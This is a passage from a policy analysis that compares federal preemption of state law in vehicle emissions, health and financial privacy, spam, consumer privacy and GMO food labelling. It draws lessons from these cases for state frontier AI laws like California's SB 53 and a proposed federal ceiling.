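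Congress exempted California because its air pollution was unusually bad. Some members also saw the state as a "unique laboratory" that could develop pollution controls for the rest of the country. Senator George Murphy of California told the Senate that his state "asks only that no roadblocks be put in its path", a remark that Judge Beryl Howell quotes in her 2026 opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*.

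Howell describes the 1977 amendment as an expansion of this limited experiment. It helped states that had to write plans for meeting federal air quality standards but could not regulate emissions from new cars, one of their main sources of pollution. Requiring these states to copy California's standards exactly limited carmakers' costs. The Congressional Research Service dates the power to copy those standards to 1990, but Congress created it in 1977 and added only the "third vehicle" wording in 1990.

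### How far California's rules spread

By 2025 California had received more than 100 waivers, and 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of its standards. California estimates that it and these states together accounted for more than 40% of new cars and other light vehicles registered in the United States in 2023, and 25% of new heavy vehicles. California has about 12% of the country's population, so the states that chose to adopt its standards accounted for most of the 40%.

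Some of California's rules also became federal ones. In 2002 California became the first state to pass a law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars, and its regulators adopted limits in 2004. More than a dozen states copied them. In 2010 federal regulators set national limits for model years 2012 to 2016, which reached about the same level as California's by the final year.

California then agreed to treat cars that met the federal limits as meeting its own, much like the federal equivalence clause in SB 53. California's regulators also kept control of this option. When the first Trump administration proposed weakening the federal limits in 2018, the regulators restricted the option to cars that met the federal limits already adopted.

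A Supreme Court decision also contributed to the federal rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court held that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from cars and had to decide whether they endangered the public. The agency found in December 2009 that they did, which obliged it to set standards. But California had given it a worked-out rule to build on, and the states that copied that rule had given carmakers a reason to want a single national standard.

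### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995). He argued that competition among governments for business can strengthen their rules, despite the common worry that it will keep weakening them. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standard. Once it has paid to do so, it has less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere, and may even welcome it as a burden on competitors that haven't yet adapted. Vogel's main example was cars. In 1990 Congress raised the national emission standards to California's level and again left the state free to go further.

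The effect depends on the size of the market, because companies can leave a small one. It is also stronger when making different versions of a product for different places is expensive. If a company can cheaply make a cleaner car for California and a dirtier one for Ohio, California's rule won't have much effect on the cars sold in Ohio.

Cars easily meet the condition about market size but only partly meet the one about variation. For years manufacturers sold one version of some models in California and a "49-state" version elsewhere. The market alone did not spread California's standard nationwide, so section 177, which lets other states adopt it, mattered a great deal. Each state that adopted California's rule shrank the market for the 49-state version.

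The effect of California's more recent electric car rules outside the state depends even more on other states adopting them. Advanced Clean Cars II requires electric vehicles to make up 35% of new car sales in California in 2026 and 100% in 2035, according to *DOJ files suit to end California's unlawful climate and auto power grab* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group that opposes the rule. A carmaker could meet this quota by sending more of its electric cars to California and more of its petrol cars to Ohio, in which case the quota would change what people drive in Ohio only if Ohio adopted it too.

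### A permission that Washington can withdraw

For several decades nobody seriously challenged California's waivers, until the state began to regulate greenhouse gases. Since then, the EPA's waiver decisions have mostly followed the president's party.

| Date | President | Federal decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Bush | EPA refuses a waiver for California's greenhouse gas limits |
| 2009 | Obama | EPA grants it |
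| 2013 | Obama | EPA grants a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars I, a package of greenhouse gas limits and electric car quotas |
| 2019 | Trump | EPA withdraws the parts of that waiver on greenhouse gases and electric cars |
| 2022 | Biden | EPA restores them |
| January 2025 | Biden | EPA grants a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II |
| June 2025 | Trump | Trump signs resolutions in which Congress disapproves that waiver and two for heavy trucks |

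A carmaker needs years to design a vehicle, and the standard may change twice before the vehicle goes on sale. States that adopted California's standards face the same uncertainty but have no say in the waiver.

The 2025 resolutions did more damage to California's position than the 2019 withdrawal. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent federal rule without the usual 60 votes in the Senate. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explained that if the resolutions survived in court, neither California nor the states that had copied it could enforce the three standards. The EPA also could not issue "substantially the same" waivers without a new Act of Congress, so a later president could not restore the waivers the way Biden's EPA had in 2022.

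Supporters of the resolutions argued for uniformity. One senator said in the debate that federal preemption lets carmakers "build the same vehicles for use by drivers all across the country" (Congressional Record, 2025). This was a weak objection to having two standards, because a car built to California's standard was already legal everywhere. It was a stronger objection to the electric car quotas, which control how many of each kind of car a company can sell in each state.

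### The lawsuits in late 2026

California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. They mainly argue that the Congressional Review Act covers only rules, which set general policy, and that a waiver is an order, which decides a particular case. Jenner & Block note that the EPA had consistently treated waivers as outside the Act, even during Trump's first term. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, the states also cite the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian. Both had concluded that the Act did not cover these waivers. Legal Planet's *Congress Lacks the Power to Overturn California's Car Waiver* (2025) warned Republicans that a future Congress could use the same method against federal waivers that benefit their own states.

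The government replies that the procedure was lawful and that Congress has final authority. "California lost a vote in Congress," it wrote in a motion quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). "That does not violate the law." The states have the better argument about what a waiver is, but they may still lose, because courts rarely overturn a measure that both chambers have passed and a president has signed, and the Congressional Review Act restricts judicial review.

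Judge Haywood Gilliam heard the government's motion to dismiss the case on 19 February 2026 (Oregon Department of Justice, *Vehicle Emissions Standards*). He was sceptical of the states' claim under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, and said that nobody had ever used their theory to strike down legislation (California Insider, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). In July an appeals court ruled that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers could join the case. The case was still pending in early November.

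Meanwhile, the EPA tried to repeat the method, announcing on 12 June 2026 that it was sending Congress four more waivers, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The oldest dated from 2009. The EPA argued that waivers are rules because they have "prospective, national effects" through the states that copy California's standards. It is right about the effects, but each waiver answers one state's application, which is why the agency had called them orders for decades.

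Judge Howell blocked the attempt on 2 September. Mindock (2026), in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, reports that she found the EPA's old and new positions "irreconcilable". Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reports that she also ordered the agency to restore the position as it was before June. Her order was a preliminary injunction, meaning she thought California was likely to win but had not finally decided the case.

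The administration appealed on 15 September. On 4 November, senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling. By then, the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers under the fast-track procedure (Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The Democratic majorities that take over in January are unlikely to vote for repeal. They also could not easily undo the 2025 resolutions, because Trump could veto the bill. For the next two years, California's best chance of recovering the three waivers those resolutions revoked is in court.

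Even a victory there might not be enough. In March 2026 the federal government sued California under a different statute, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. In its complaint (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), the government argues that the Act bars state laws "related to fuel economy standards". Cars emit less carbon dioxide mainly by burning less fuel, so the argument could apply to most of California's greenhouse gas rules. The Act has no waiver procedure, as the government points out in JURIST's *US federal government sues California over electric vehicle mandate*. If the courts agree with the government, permission under the Clean Air Act would not protect those rules.

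The dispute has also hurt manufacturers. Daimler, Volvo and other truck makers had agreed with California's air regulator to follow the state's truck standards. In August 2025 they sued the regulator, complaining that they were "caught in a crossfire between two sovereigns" (JURIST's *US sues California over truck emission standards*). The U.S. Department of Justice joined the dispute, arguing that California was using the agreement to enforce standards that federal law now preempted. Truck makers were left unsure which standard applied, even though the system was meant to limit them to two clear ones.

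### Applying the scheme to AI developers

Frontier models fit Vogel's conditions better than cars do. Training a separate model for one state would cost far more than fitting a different exhaust system, and California is too large a market for a major developer to abandon over a safety report. Disclosure can reach other states even without those conditions. A published safety framework is available in every state at once, whereas California's exhaust limits cleaned the air in Ohio only if people there bought cleaner cars. Other states therefore add less by copying California's disclosure rules than they did by copying its exhaust limits.

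Requiring states to copy California's rules exactly would do more damage in AI than in vehicle emissions. States now copy California's AI law by choice and add to it. Under a version of section 177, developers would have had fewer duties to track, but New York could not have kept its 72-hour reporting deadline unless California had adopted it first. Neither Illinois nor any other state could have required audits, because California's legislators had just dropped them.

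Congress would also struggle to justify giving one state the exception for AI. California got its exception for vehicle emissions because Los Angeles had worse smog than most of the country and the state had already regulated it. But a catastrophe caused by an AI model could happen anywhere. California has many of the developers and passed its frontier law first, but Illinois now checks developers' compliance more strictly.

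A federal agency deciding on waivers for AI laws would find it harder to compare standards than the EPA does. The EPA can compare limits in grams per mile, but it is much less clear whether a yearly audit protects people better than a shorter reporting deadline. The process could also be too slow. California asked for the Advanced Clean Cars II waiver in May 2023 and received it about 20 months later. Illinois enacted its audit requirement just over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. States that copy California's standards must give carmakers two years' notice, which makes sense for factories, but a developer can change a report much faster.

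The frontier AI laws have an advantage over California's car standards because states do not currently need federal permission to regulate frontier models. The three laws are also independent of one another, so if a court struck down SB 53, New York's and Illinois's laws would remain in force. By contrast, the states that copied California's car standards lost them when California did.

If Congress added a waiver to a ceiling like the FRONTIER Act's, it would give up much of that security. The Commerce Department would probably decide which state laws could survive, and Trump has already told that department to list the state AI laws it considers onerous. A savings clause naming the protected laws would be safer for the states. The Congressional Review Act doesn't apply to statutes, so Congress would have to pass a new law to remove the clause, which would usually take 60 votes in the Senate.

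## Privacy and spam: federal floors, a federal ceiling and state copying

Congress has regulated personal data one industry at a time. Its health and financial privacy laws are floors, while its commercial email law is mostly a ceiling. It has passed no general consumer privacy law, and states have filled the gap largely by copying one another.

### A floor with a test for "more stringent"

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to a federal Privacy Rule that limits what hospitals, insurers and other health businesses may do with patients' records. Congress wanted stricter state privacy laws to survive, so the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to define "more stringent" when it wrote the rule.

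Under the regulation, published in the eCFR as *Preemption of State Law*, a state provision is "contrary" to a federal one if nobody could obey both or if the state provision would obstruct the federal law's purposes. Otherwise, both apply. A contrary state provision generally survives only if it is more stringent, although the regulation makes separate exceptions for matters such as disease reporting.

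The test for whether a state rule is more stringent depends on the kind of provision. A limit on disclosure qualifies if it forbids something the federal rule would allow. A rule on access qualifies if it gives patients greater rights to see or correct their records, and a rule on record-keeping qualifies if it requires more detail or longer storage.

Suppose a state statute requires hospitals to give patients copies of their records within 15 days, and also requires nursing homes to give a dead resident's records to the surviving spouse on request. The federal rule allows 30 days for copies. A hospital can obey both deadlines by meeting the shorter one, so both apply. HHS's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* uses faster access as its example of a more stringent law. The rule on spouses is preempted, even though the same statute sets a stricter deadline, because it gives access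 to records that the federal rule keeps confidential.

Florida had a similar rule, which let spouses and certain others see a nursing home resident's records for any reason. When several nursing homes refused such requests, HHS agreed with them, but a state agency cited them for breaking Florida law. In *OPIS Management Resources LLC v. Secretary Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit sided with the nursing homes and held that federal law displaced Florida's rule.

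While HHS was writing the rule, the Hawaii lieutenant governor's office requested a blanket exemption, arguing that the state's new health privacy law was stricter overall. HHS refused, in comments that the law firm Bricker Graydon reprints in *HIPAA Regulations*. It said that Congress had required a comparison of individual provisions, not whole laws, and that it would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to decide which provisions to weigh on each side. Comparing individual provisions would also suit a federal AI law that preserved "stronger" state rules, since officials can rank two reporting deadlines more easily than two whole statutes.

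HHS also decided that a state could let patients sue over privacy violations, even though HIPAA has no comparable remedy. A state can therefore add both stricter rules and a new way to enforce privacy.

### States that chose not to exceed the floor

Hawaii later gave up much of the freedom it had tried to protect. By 2012 it had more than 50 laws and rules on health privacy. The Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Health Care Information* (2012) found that these imposed "unnecessary administrative costs" and hindered doctors who needed information while treating patients. The bill provided that any disclosure allowed by the federal Privacy Rule would also comply with state law, with exceptions for matters such as disease reporting and evidence in court.

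Hawaii's legislators accepted the federal privacy standard even though some of their own laws were stricter. This approach works somewhat like the federal equivalence clause in SB 53, but has no test of equivalence.

Hawaii's legislators gave no figure for the costs they described. When HHS was writing the rule, a drug company and a group of health providers also warned that stricter state laws could hinder medical research, but they had not measured any such effect.

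The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker estimated in 2009 that state laws limiting hospitals' release of patient information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by about a quarter. This is a serious drawback, but it comes from strict rules and not necessarily from differences between states. An equally strict federal ceiling might have slowed adoption everywhere.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 sets a similar floor for financial privacy. A bank must generally tell customers before it shares their private information with an unaffiliated company and give them a chance to opt out. It can share the information more freely with its own affiliates. A state law still applies if it gives anyone "greater" protection. The Act's savings clause, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, leaves that judgement to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a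 federal agency.

California used this freedom to pass its Financial Information Privacy Act, which is discussed in *Relationship of GLBA to State Privacy, Data Breach, and Insurance Laws* (Pepper, Ross and Diamond, 2023). The act generally requires banks to get customers' consent before sharing their information with unaffiliated companies. This is an opt-in rule, so a customer who does not respond has not consented.

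Few states have followed. The CFPB's *State Consumer Privacy Laws and the Monetization of Consumer Financial Data* (2024) examined 18 new state privacy laws and found that all of them exempted financial data covered by the federal Act. All except California's also exempted financial institutions themselves, a category that includes payday lenders and debt collectors as well as banks. Someone in one of those 17 states may be able to make a clothing shop delete their data but have no such right against a payday lender.

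The CFPB thought this effect was "perhaps unintended". Legislators may have assumed that federal law already covered the subject, or they may have wanted to avoid a fight with banks. Either way, this weakens Buzbee's case for floors a little, because most states had the power to correct a weak federal rule and did not use it.

### The spam law that arrived just before California's

In September 2003, California's governor signed SB 186, which banned unsolicited commercial email to or from Californians unless the recipient had agreed to receive it or already did business with the sender. Consumers Union called it a model for the whole country. The law was to take effect on 1 January 2004.

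Marketers "aggressively lobbied Congress" to override California's law before it took effect, according to *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003). President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, and it took effect on the day California's law would have. The federal Act lets companies email anyone who hasn't opted out, but they must give a postal address and avoid deceptive subject lines.

More than 35 states had anti-spam laws by the time Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, according to Dorsey's *New Federal Antispam Law* (2004). The Act's preemption clause (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) displaces state laws written specifically to control commercial email, so states can't require senders to get consent first. States may still punish falsehood and deception in these messages and apply general laws on subjects such as trespass, fraud and computer crime. State attorneys general and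 internet providers can sue under the Act, but people who receive spam cannot.

In *CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2009) found that the new law had no observable effect on the amount of spam. The study analysed about two million spam messages sent between 1998 and 2008, which a software site had collected through email addresses set up as bait. The law also had no effect on compliance with two of the three requirements tested, and compliance with the third fell. The number of messages from American computers didn't change either, so spammers apparently hadn't moved abroad to escape the law.

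The Federal Trade Commission was more positive. It reported to Congress that the volume of spam had begun to fall, but acknowledged that better filters might deserve more of the credit (Mark 2005, *FTC*). The security company MessageLabs found that spam's share of email had risen from 60% to 80% in the Act's first year. Kigerl points out that the commission was counting messages, while MessageLabs was measuring spam as a proportion of email.

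Enforcement may have mattered more than the Act's passage. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), a later study of 5.5 million messages, found that months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam. It found no such relationship for fines. These are correlations, but they fit the explanation that a spammer with a large income can treat a fine as a business expense.

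None of this proves that California's law would have worked better. Much spam came from criminals who used hijacked computers and would have ignored either an opt-in or an opt-out rule. Kigerl expected an opt-in rule to make more difference to legitimate marketers, who would probably obey it. Congress displaced California's rule before anyone could enforce it, and the federal rule is still opt-out more than 20 years later, so nobody has been able to test this prediction there. Buzbee associates this loss of evidence with ceilings.

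### Why Congress has passed no general privacy law

Most consumer data falls outside these industry laws, and Congress has tried several times to cover it. In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have displaced most state privacy laws, with exceptions. Both members who voted against it were California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, then objected that it did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and the House never voted on it. Senator Maria Cantwell, chair of the responsible Senate committee, also thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

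Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Their draft combined preemption, which Republicans wanted, with a right for individuals to sue, which Democrats wanted. California's attorney general and 14 other attorneys general asked Congress to make the bill a floor instead. The committee cancelled a vote in June after House Republican leaders objected to the bill. Civil rights groups had also turned against it because a new draft dropped protections against discrimination. The bill lost some support over preemption, but these other disputes did more to stop it.

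The current proposal has narrower political support. A working group of House Republicans wrote the SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce introduced on 22 April 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026, *SECURE Data Act*). Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, judged that its broad preemption and other departures from the earlier bills had deepened the divisions between the parties. Democrats have favoured a national floor that lets states respond to new technology (Bloomberg Government, *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*).

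The bill seems to have gone no further than a subcommittee hearing on 3 June, where members split along party lines, according to StateScoop (2026). It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Republicans keep proposing preemption, and Democrats have usually wanted strong enforcement in return. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are attempting a similar exchange for AI. The privacy bills show that such an exchange can win a committee vote of 53 to 2 and still fail, because legislators from the state with the strongest law have the most to lose.

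### How Virginia's law became the model

California passed the country's first general consumer privacy law in 2018, and its voters strengthened it two years later. Virginia passed the second in 2021. Virginia's law is more lenient in most respects. It has no specialised privacy regulator, doesn't cover employees' data and gives nobody a right to sue, whereas Californians can sue over some data breaches. But it is stricter on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Virginia requires companies to get consent before using such data, while Californians have to ask a company to limit its use.

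Most other states that passed privacy laws chose Virginia's design. The CFPB compared 18 state laws, and the 16 from outside California and Virginia all broadly follow Virginia's approach. So does Tennessee's law, which the agency left out. By June 2026, supporters of the federal bill counted 22 states with privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

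The two designs are more alike than they may appear. All 18 laws give people the right to see their data, have it deleted and take it to another company, rights that came from the European Union's data protection law. But Virginia exempts whole financial institutions, as do all 16 later laws, while California does not.

Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the Virginia privacy bill and had increased its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. Lobbyists then secured laws modeled on Virginia's in other states. OpenAI's Lehane cites this as a precedent for states adopting AI laws that match one another.

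Amazon's draft is strong evidence that Virginia's law suited large technology companies, but weaker evidence about why more than a dozen other legislatures made the same choice. Part-time legislators with few staff have good reasons to borrow a text that another state has already passed, whoever wrote it, and several legislatures also changed the text.

| State | Main departure from Virginia's law |
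|---|---|
| Utah and Iowa, as first enacted | No right to correct data, and no consent requirement for sensitive data |
| Colorado | Companies must obey a browser signal that opts the user out of data sales and targeted advertising |
| Oregon | People can ask for a list of the specific companies that received personal data |
| Minnesota | People can question the result of automated profiling |
| Maryland | Companies may not sell sensitive data, even with consent |

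Utah and Iowa passed weaker laws soon after Virginia passed its own, while the states lower in the table passed stronger ones. Maryland's 2024 law made the largest change. Most of these laws let a company collect whatever it needs for the purposes it has disclosed. Maryland limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer has requested, so a torch app could not justify collecting its users' locations by disclosing the practice in a privacy policy.

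States have had much less success adding a general right to sue. Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill in 2024 that would have let people sue some large companies. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, partly because the right to sue would have made Vermont a national outlier. Washington State created a right to sue in 2023, but only in a law about health data.

### What copying achieved

Copying gave people in about 20 states basic rights that Congress had failed to provide. It also made the laws similar enough for many companies to build one compliance programme and adjust it for each state.

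State copying did not satisfy the companies that wanted uniformity, and business groups still want Congress to preempt the state laws. Most of those laws share a design, but at the June 2026 hearing the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements. State AI laws that copy one another may also fail to end the demand for a federal ceiling, because businesses can cite any remaining difference as a reason for one.

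The copied design is also the basis for a proposed federal ceiling. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) notes that the SECURE Data Act mainly follows the framework that most states with privacy laws have adopted. PYMNTS, citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft was closely based on Kentucky's law, which has no private right to sue. If Congress passed the bill, the design that Amazon drafted for Virginia would bind California, which did not adopt it, and would probably override much of what Maryland added.

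This risk should concern supporters of strong AI laws more than the danger that copying will freeze state law. State privacy law did not freeze, although three years passed between Virginia's statute and Maryland's. But each state that adopted the common design made it look more like a national consensus, and so a more natural choice for Congress. The common design for frontier AI came from California, so California would lose less if Congress copied it. Illinois, which added audits, would be in the position Maryland is in on privacy.

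### Where AI developers differ

A state privacy law protects that state's residents. A company can ask where its customers live, then let Virginians delete their data and refuse the same request from Ohioans. When another state copies Virginia's law, its residents gain rights they didn't have. A second state that requires the same AI safety framework mainly adds another enforcer, so copying an AI disclosure law brings little of the benefit that copying a privacy law does.

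Compliance costs also fall on different kinds of companies. General privacy laws cover thousands of businesses, including retailers and regional firms that have never employed a privacy lawyer, and a patchwork of state laws can be a burden for them. The main duties in the frontier AI laws fall on a few large companies, which can afford to track differences between three states.

Enforcement is also easier with so few companies. CAN-SPAM failed partly because investigators could not find many of the senders, and fines meant little to those they caught. California's attorney general knows who the large AI developers are. Those companies also have reputations to protect, although a $1 million penalty may deter them no more than fines deterred spammers.

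When an industry has few companies, one firm's change of position can decide what a state enacts. Technology companies mostly united against private lawsuits over privacy, and no state that copied Virginia's privacy law has added a general right to sue. AI developers are divided over stricter state laws, so legislators who want to exceed the common standard can usually find a large developer to support them. They would lose that support if the developers united against a particular duty.

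## Food labels: a federal standard after Vermont's disclosure law

Vermont's Act 120 is the closest American precedent for SB 53, because it regulated what food companies disclosed rather than what they sold. From 1 July 2016, it required labels on packaged food made with genetic engineering and sold in Vermont. Twenty-eight days later, President Obama signed a federal law that displaced it. The federal labeling requirement did not become fully mandatory until 2022.

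### Vermont's law

Genetic engineering means altering an organism's DNA in a laboratory, for instance to help maize survive a weedkiller. Vermont's Act 120 required companies to print "produced with genetic engineering" on the package, with variations for food that was partly or possibly engineered. The state could seek fines of up to $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product.

Vermont Public's *GMO labeling bill to become law* (2014) reports that the state House passed the bill by 114 votes to 30. Many opponents agreed that people had a right to know what they were eating but feared a lawsuit from national food producers, so legislators included a legal defence fund. Unlike the labelling laws Connecticut and Maine had already passed, Vermont's would take effect without waiting for enough other states to act.

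The Grocery Manufacturers Association, the main trade group for packaged food, sued over Vermont's law. In April 2015, a federal judge refused to suspend the labelling requirement, treating it as a purely factual disclosure for First Amendment purposes. The appeal was still undecided when the law took effect. The ruling modestly supports the view that SB 53's factual disclosures are constitutional.

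The association wanted one federal law instead of differing state laws. According to The Commons' *GMO labeling bill now law in Vermont*, an industry coalition cited a Cornell professor's estimate that a similar New York bill would cost families an average of $500 a year. Printing a few words costs far less, so the estimate presumably assumed that companies would change their ingredients to avoid the label.

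### Why companies labelled food outside Vermont

Vermont has about 0.2% of the country's population, so its market was far too small to produce the California effect. Food companies could have stopped selling there, and Coca-Cola warned that some of its less popular drinks might be temporarily unavailable.

Distribution made Vermont's law harder to avoid. Companies could not always guarantee where a package would end up, which encouraged them to label products nationwide, according to Food Safety Magazine's *GMO Testing, Traceability and the Vermont Labeling Law*. A warehouse that supplies shops in Vermont may also supply New York and New Hampshire, and keeping separate stocks of the same product for each state is expensive.

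Campbell Soup broke with the rest of the industry in January 2016 by supporting a single mandatory federal label. Food Processing's *Will GMO/BE Labeling Hurt Food and Beverage Sales?* quotes the company's claim to be the first major food company to do so. In March, General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide, because labelling them for one state would raise costs too much. Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra announced similar plans within days. Food Processing found that Vermont's wording had become the most common on packages, so shoppers in other states saw it too.

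### How Congress replaced it

Congress first tried to block the state laws without replacing them. In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have preempted state labelling laws and left labelling voluntary. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Section by section summary of the chairman's mark* describes a similar Senate draft, which would have preempted the state laws and required a report to Congress on what information shoppers could already get. On 16 March 2016, a bill for voluntary labelling won 48 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. General Mills announced its nationwide labels two days later.

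In June, the committee's Republican chair, Pat Roberts, and its senior Democrat, Debbie Stabenow, agreed to combine preemption with a mandatory federal disclosure. Their bill passed both chambers by large majorities in July. Supporters of federal AI legislation have done much the same, proposing a moratorium first and federal duties only after it failed.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 114-403* says the bill's purpose is to preempt state and local labelling mandates and establish a uniform national standard, in that order. Preemption also took effect first. National Law Review's *Forget About Vermont!* pointed out that state laws stopped applying immediately, while companies owed no federal disclosure until the Department of Agriculture wrote a rule.

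### The two duties compared

The table compares Vermont's law with the federal standard as the department wrote it.

| | Vermont's Act 120 | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil | Covered if they came from engineered crops | Exempt if tests cannot detect modified genetic material |
| Meat and poultry | Most products containing them exempt | Exempt only if they are the main ingredient |
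| Small amounts | Exempt up to 0.9% of the product's weight | Exempt up to 5% of each ingredient, if accidental or unavoidable |
| Wording | "Produced with genetic engineering" | "Bioengineered" |
| Where shoppers find it | In words on the package | In words or a symbol on the package, or through a digital code or text message |
| Start of the duty | 1 July 2016 | Fully mandatory on 1 January 2022 |
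| Enforcement | Up to $1,000 a day for each product | Audits with published summaries; no fines or recalls |

The federal standard was stricter than Vermont's law in some respects. Campbell had complained that, because of Vermont's exemption for meat, the state would require a label on SpaghettiOs but not on SpaghettiOs with meatballs. The federal rule treats the two alike, and it applies in all 50 states.

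But for almost five and a half years, no state could require a label and the federal government did not fully require one either. Congress had given the department two years to write the rule. The department missed that deadline by almost five months, then gave companies three more years to comply. Some companies, including Campbell and General Mills, kept labelling voluntarily, so shoppers still got some of the information. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a similar gap for safety frameworks, lasting about a year.

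The federal ceiling also covers products that the federal disclosure duty does not, as The National Provisioner's *Congress passes federal GMO labeling law* noted when the bill passed. The U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) bars states from requiring labels for engineered seeds and restaurant food but requires no federal disclosure for either. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), the department also reads the ban as covering more kinds of genetic engineering than the disclosure rule does.

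States may be able to strengthen the federal law's weak enforcement. The law bars state disclosure requirements for covered foods only if they are "not identical" to its own, and it preserves remedies under state law. A state could presumably adopt the federal requirement word for word and add a fine for violating it.

### What the courts changed

Companies can satisfy the federal rule with a QR code that shoppers scan with a phone. Congress suspected that this might not work well in a shop and ordered a study. After reading it, the department concluded that QR codes would not give shoppers sufficient access to the information. It kept the QR code option anyway and added a separate one that let shoppers request the information by text message.

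Grocers and campaign groups sued in 2020. One of them, Natural Grocers, tried to keep engineered food out of its 162 stores and had to pay to identify products that the rule exempted. In 2022, a district judge ruled both phone-based options unlawful but left them in force while the department reconsidered them.

The Ninth Circuit went further on 31 October 2025. It ordered the judge to cancel both options from a future date, and it rejected the exemption for refined food. The department had reasoned that food did not contain modified genetic material if tests could not detect any. The court replied that a test may not be sensitive enough to detect material that is there. But it upheld the word "bioengineered", even though the department had admitted that other terms were more familiar to shoppers.

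On 3 August 2026, the district court cancelled all three provisions, effective 1 January 2028, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). The department had asked for another year. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, expects the change to affect crisps, fizzy drinks and other products that rely on refined corn oil or sugar.

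The department may still be able to exempt some of them. The Ninth Circuit held that the department could set a threshold for modified material below which food needs no label, if it justified the figure properly. The law firm Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* reports that the department planned to propose a new definition in summer 2026 and new rules on digital disclosure in spring 2027. As of 26 August, it had not sent a proposal to the White House budget office for review.

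These rulings will bring the federal standard closer to Vermont's law, more than 11 years after that law took effect. But judges could correct the department only where its rules conflicted with the statute. Congress covered food that "contains" modified genetic material, while Vermont covered food produced with genetic engineering. A bag of sugar will therefore still need no federal label if refining removes all the modified DNA. Courts also cannot add the fines that Congress left out.

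### What the labels did to buyers

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, estimated that labelling in Vermont reduced opposition to engineered food by 19%, although opponents of mandatory labels had feared that shoppers would take them as a warning. The study compared changes in attitudes in Vermont with changes nationwide. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys asked different questions. Vermont's asked how strongly people opposed such food, and the national one asked how concerned they were about it (Purdue University, *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food*, 2018).

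Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, found that Vermont's mandatory GMO label had no effect on demand in a market where many products already carried voluntary "non-GMO" labels. But the legislative process made people aware of the subject, which raised sales of non-GMO products before the mandate began.

Sugar prices changed more noticeably. Almost all American beet sugar comes from engineered plants and cane sugar does not, though Lusk points out that the two are chemically identical. They sold as the same commodity until mid-2016, when cane sugar became more expensive. Carter and Schaefer (2018), in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, estimated that the labelling initiative caused a discount of about 13% on beet sugar.

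The most likely explanation for these findings is that food manufacturers, who buy a lot of sugar, switched to cane to avoid the label, while most shoppers carried on as before. SB 53 could work the same way. Few people will read a developer's safety framework, but a developer may improve its testing to avoid the embarrassment of publishing a weak result. The sugar market also shows a danger of disclosure laws, since companies paid more to avoid an ingredient identical to its replacement.

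### The federal law that spared safety warnings

Congress had set a different limit on state law in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which created the standard nutrition panel on packaged food. The Act bars states from imposing requirements on nutrition labels, health claims and several other subjects that differ in any way from the federal requirements. However, it exempts state requirements for warnings about the safety of a food or one of its components.

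This exception left room for Proposition 65, which California's voters had passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. California can't require crisp makers to list fat and salt in its own format, but the 1990 Act did not stop it from seeking a cancer warning about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when potatoes are fried. The state sued several manufacturers in 2005, and in 2008 Frito-Lay and others agreed to reduce the acrylamide in their crisps.

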